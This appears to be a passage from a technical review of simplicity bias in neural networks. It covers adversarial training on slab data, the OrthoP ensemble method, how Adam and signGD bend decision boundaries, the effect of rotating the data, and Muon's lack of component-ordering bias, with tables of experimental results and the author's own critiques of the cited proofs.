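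Adversarial training seems more promising, because a classifier that uses many cues can withstand larger perturbations. Each training step finds the perturbation of length at most ε that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the perturbed input. Shah and colleagues tried this on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, and made the gaps between the 7-slabs three times as wide. On this data, a classifier that uses every cue can withstand perturbations of length up to 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that uses only the 5-slabs.

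With ε up to 0.25, networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each learned to classify both clean and perturbed inputs perfectly, but used only the 5-slabs. With ε of 0.30 or more, they stayed at 50% accuracy. Networks with 200 units per layer already failed at an ε of 0.2, and networks with 2,000 units per layer did no better than those with 1,000.

For small ε, the 5-slabs are enough, so training doesn't push the network to learn anything else. For large ε, the network needs the 7-slabs but fails to learn at all. Shah and colleagues attribute this failure to optimisation. One likely reason is that a perturbation of length 0.3 can move an example across the gap between two neighbouring 7-slabs. Learning one 7-slab therefore brings no benefit, and the network would have to learn several at once.

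The same thing happened with MNIST-CIFAR images, where the perturbation could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of three deep networks on perturbed images from almost zero to between 98% and 99%, but they still relied on the digit alone, because it is robust enough without the photograph. (The paper's table labels the relevant column as randomising the photograph, but its values of about 50% fit the text only if the digit was randomised.)

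### Training a second network on what the first ignores

Morwani and colleagues force the second network to be different. Their method, OrthoP, has four steps:

- train a first network in the rich regime;
- take the few singular directions in which its hidden weights are largest;
- remove those directions from every input and train a second network on the rest;
- average the two networks' outputs.

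For the independent features model, they prove that the first network's output depends only on the linear coordinate x₁ and the second's only on the other coordinates. In the limit that their main theorem describes, all the first network's hidden weights point along x₁, so OrthoP removes that direction. Every example then has x₁ = 0, so the second network has no linear cue to use. The result also holds if the data are rotated, because OrthoP removes a direction rather than a coordinate. But the proof relies on the main theorem's doubtful assumptions about training.

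Using image features, Morwani and colleagues compared OrthoP with training two networks from different random weights. For each method, they measured the share of the better network's mistakes that the other network avoided.

| Dataset | Mistakes not shared, independent training | Mistakes not shared, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 3.87% | 21.15% |
| Imagenette | 6.6% | 11.44% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.53% |
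| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.0% | 5.56% |

The figure for MNIST-CIFAR means little because the networks make very few mistakes there and its spread is 7.89 points. On the other datasets the difference is clear. Independently trained networks were almost copies of each other, with output correlations above 0.99 within each class. The same similarity made the ensembles fail on slab data.

Morwani and colleagues also added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the image features. On all four datasets, the averaged OrthoP pair lost accuracy more slowly than an averaged pair of independently trained networks.

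This does not show that the second network uses a different kind of cue. Suppose two linear classifiers separate the classes equally well and have weight vectors of the same length. Averaging their outputs reduces the noise by a factor of √2 if the vectors are perpendicular, because the noise in one output is then independent of the noise in the other, but it has no effect if the vectors are identical. OrthoP makes the directions perpendicular by construction, so averaging gives some robustness to noise even when both networks use much the same information.

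OrthoP helps only if the remaining directions carry a valid cue. If they contain only noise, the second network can only memorise its training examples, and averaging adds its errors to the first network's output. If the nonlinear cue lies along the same direction as the linear one, OrthoP removes both. Whoever trains the network must also choose how many directions to remove. On Imagenette, where Morwani and colleagues removed ten, the second network was almost eight points less accurate than the first.

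Averaging also gives the first network's output half the weight. On LSN, the linear solution outputs x₁, and a rescaled slab solution with biases outputs 2|x₂| − 1. When the cues disagree, one output is 1 and the other is −1, so the average is zero and the pair makes no prediction. OrthoP can therefore provide a second network that uses the nonlinear cue, but choosing between the two networks when they disagree requires information beyond the training data.

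### Why Adam can bend the boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues keep a single network and change the optimiser. Their data consist of two informative coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and sometimes further noise coordinates. When the clusters have the same spread σ in both coordinates, their centres are:

- positives at (μ₁, μ) and (μ₁, −μ), with equal probability;
- negatives at (−μ₃, 0),

where μ₁ = (μ/2)(ω − 1/ω) and μ₃ = (μ/2)(ω + 1/ω). These values make the best possible boundary pass through the origin, which a network without biases needs. When σ is small, that boundary is close to ωx₁ + |x₂| = 0. For ω = 2, it lies at a distance of 1.12μ from all three centres. The straight boundary x₁ = 0 is only 0.75μ from the two positive ones.

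The theorems concern two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights of ±1. They assume unlimited data and the loss −y f(x), which keeps falling as correct outputs grow. The gradient on each example therefore doesn't shrink as the network learns, and the units don't affect one another. If a network ignores the second cue in this setting, it cannot be because learning the first cue left too little error to learn from.

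As in the one-unit calculation for LSN, the two positive clusters' pushes on a unit's slab weight partly cancel. For ω = 2 and μ/σ = 1, if a unit has a positive output weight and equal hidden weights, the gradient formula gives a push on the slab weight that is a third of the push on the linear weight. If the slab weight is a tenth of the linear weight, the ratio of the pushes falls to a twentieth. Gradient flow therefore keeps shrinking the slab's share of the weights and turns the unit towards the linear direction.

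Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If the gradient is steady, the weight moves by the same amount at every step, however small the gradient is. Without the running averages, Adam becomes signGD, which moves every weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. A slab push that is a twentieth of the linear push then moves a weight just as far.

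Vasudeva and colleagues prove the following for d = 2 and equal spreads:

- **Gradient flow** (ω ≥ 2, μ/σ ≥ 0.8): units with positive output weights end up along (1, 0), and the others along (−1, 0). The boundary is straight.
- **signGD** (ω ≥ 2, 0.8 ≤ μ/σ ≤ 1.5, tiny starting weights): units with positive output weights end up along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the sign of their starting slab weight. The others end up along (−1, 0), because the sign of their slab push reverses at every step and the movements cancel.

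In a wide network, half of the positive units take each diagonal direction. The output under signGD is then proportional to

¼φ(x₁ + x₂) + ¼φ(x₁ − x₂) − ½φ(−x₁),

which is zero along the bent line 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. The slope of this line does not depend on ω, since signGD discards the sizes of the gradients. The boundary is therefore closer to the best one than a straight line would be for ω = 2, but the match is not exact.

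The theorem for gradient flow appears to need an upper limit on μ/σ when ω is less than 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Its proof bounds a density by its minimum, where the argument needs its maximum. With ω = 2 and μ/σ = 10, a unit with a positive output weight and equal hidden weights is active on nearly all of one positive cluster and very little of the other. Gradient flow turns the unit towards the centre of the first cluster, and it never reaches the linear direction. For ω = 2, this begins at a μ/σ of about 5.5. It agrees with Vasudeva and colleagues' result for clusters that shrink to points, where about 15% of the units point at a single positive point under gradient descent. Under signGD about 30% do, so the boundary bends more. The same is true of Adam with very long running averages, which they analyse only for the shrunken clusters.

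A third theorem shows that the bent boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0 makes fewer errors than the straight boundary x₁ = 0 if ω is between 2 and 12 and the clusters are far enough apart. With equal spreads, μ/σ must be at least 0.8ω, and therefore at least 1.6. The signGD theorem requires μ/σ to be at most 1.5, so no dataset meets the conditions of both. The bent boundary still seems to be better when the clusters are closer together. For ω = 2 and μ/σ = 1, a direct calculation gives an error of 15.1% for the bent boundary and 16.6% for the straight one.

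Adam also learned a nonlinear boundary in experiments that relaxed most of the assumptions, using finite samples, the logistic loss, and batches of 50 examples. It kept an advantage of about half a percentage point with 100 coordinates, but the noise coordinates had a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 for the informative ones. Stronger noise might have had a larger effect, because an optimiser that scales up small gradients also scales up the small random gradients on the noise coordinates.

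### Does Adam's advantage survive a rotation?

Adam rescales each weight separately, so rotating the data could remove Adam's advantage. Gradient descent does not depend on the coordinates in this way, because rotating the inputs and the starting weights just rotates the weights at every later step.

Two coordinates are enough to show the effect. Let A be the push along the linear direction and B the push along the slab direction. In the original coordinates, the combined push is (A, B), and signGD takes a step along (1, 1) if both are positive. After a rotation of 45°, the same push is

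(A − B, A + B)/√2.

If A is larger than B, both entries are positive and signGD again steps along (1, 1). This is now exactly the linear direction, so the slab contributes nothing. For ω = 2 and μ/σ = 1, A is at least about three times the size of B, whichever way the unit points. Rotating these clusters by 45° should therefore give signGD a straight boundary too.

With many coordinates and a random rotation, the entries of the two cue directions behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The signGD step then has components along the linear and slab directions in the ratio A : B, the same as for gradient descent, so the advantage again disappears. This calculation uses the exact gradient and leaves out Adam's running averages, but it suggests that Adam's success on the clusters depends heavily on each cue having its own coordinate.

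However, the rotation may not be the only reason Adam made no difference on the slab data. A 7-slab also gives a unit a far weaker push at the start of training than the three clusters do. Using Adam to train the network on slab data with and without the rotation would separate the two explanations.

### Adam on data with misleading cues

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimisers on data in which a simple cue predicts the label during training but is unreliable in the test. In the experiment closest to their theory, a two-layer network distinguished images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. Each image had a small coloured patch in one corner, red for the first class and green for the second, and the colours were swapped in the test images.

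They used a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit had a 95% correlation with the label. The test images form four groups, one for each combination of digit class and photograph class, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four. A third dataset uses strings of 50 bits, with a simple rule based on one bit and a complex rule based on eight.

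| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with exchanged patches, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group with the digit blacked out | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group after refitting the last layer | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| Bit strings, accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |

In the patch experiment, a linear classifier agreed with the network trained with SGD on 95.5% of test images and with the one trained with Adam on 84%. This fits the theory. The design of the images also fits it, because the patch has its own pixels and therefore its own input coordinates.

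The gains on MNIST-CIFAR are large, but a network trained with Adam that gets 14% of its worst group right still classifies by the digit most of the time. The refitted networks do much better with either optimiser, so much of the information about the photograph had reached the last hidden layer even with SGD, but the output made little use of it. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard benchmarks, two with images (Waterbirds and the CelebA face photographs) and two with text.

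Except in the patch experiment, these networks are deeper than the one in the theorems, so the theorems don't directly explain their results. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that a bias towards simple solutions can improve accuracy when the test data resemble the training data, so they don't recommend Adam for every task.

### Muon and the cost of learning everything at once

Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix G and writes it as USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values. It then replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, which leaves UVᵀ as the update, so every direction in the gradient gets an equally large step. In practice, Muon also uses momentum and an approximate formula. *To Use or not to Use Muon* uses the name Spectral GD for the exact version without momentum.

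Adam equalises the step sizes of individual weights, whereas Muon equalises step sizes along directions determined by the gradient. Rotating the inputs rotates those directions too, so a Muon update does not depend on the coordinate axes. If the rotation causes Adam to fail on the rotated slabs, it should not cause Muon to fail.

The theory of how this affects learning covers only simplified networks. In a two-layer linear network trained with squared loss from small weights, gradient flow learns the strongest component of the data first, as in the saddle-to-saddle account. It takes a time proportional to 1/s to start learning a component of strength s. Spectral GD grows all the components at the same speed. Each layer's weights have to reach about √s to fit a component, so learning it takes a time proportional to √s, and the weakest component is finished first. If one component is four times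 as strong as another, gradient flow takes four times as long to start on the weaker one, while Spectral GD finishes the weaker one in half the time. A similar theorem covers the attention heads of a linear version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

These theorems show that Muon loses one kind of simplicity bias, the order in which gradient descent learns linear components. They do not show whether a two-layer ReLU network trained with Muon would use a slab, because they cover only linear networks, which cannot represent a slab at any depth.

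The experiments with nonlinear networks show that this loss can help or hurt. *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position revealed the correct label. With SGD, the networks relied mainly on the digit's shape for much of training. With Muon, they began to use the pixel earlier, and in the end they followed it more often than the shape when the two disagreed.

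On digits without the pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon when the training pixel was faint, but lower when it was bright. The explanation follows the linear theory, in which SGD learns the stronger cue first, while Muon treats the two cues equally and learns both. SGD therefore learns the digit first when the pixel is faint and the pixel first when it is bright.

Spectral GD can also generalize worse than SGD for reasons unrelated to misleading cues. In another experiment, a network had seven input formats and seven output formats, each with its own linear layer, and a shared linear layer between them. It had to map four items to four fixed vectors, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 pairings of an input format with an output format. SGD and Spectral GD fitted those 14 equally well, but only SGD's solution worked on the other 35. The shared layer had a rank of about four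 after SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher effective rank after Spectral GD. Similarly, a two-layer transformer generalized to related new data when trained with SGD but not with Muon.

In the one-unit calculation for LSN with 100 coordinates, the first push on the slab is about a twenty-fifth of the push on the linear cue. This suggests that Spectral GD would help the slab by making the two steps equal. But the gradient from a finite batch also contains small random pushes on the 98 noise coordinates, and Spectral GD would enlarge those just as much. With fresh batches, the random pushes would change at each step and partly cancel over many steps, so the network could still learn the slab. On a small training set that the network sees repeatedly, they would keep the same direction for longer, and the network might memorise examples before it learned the slab.
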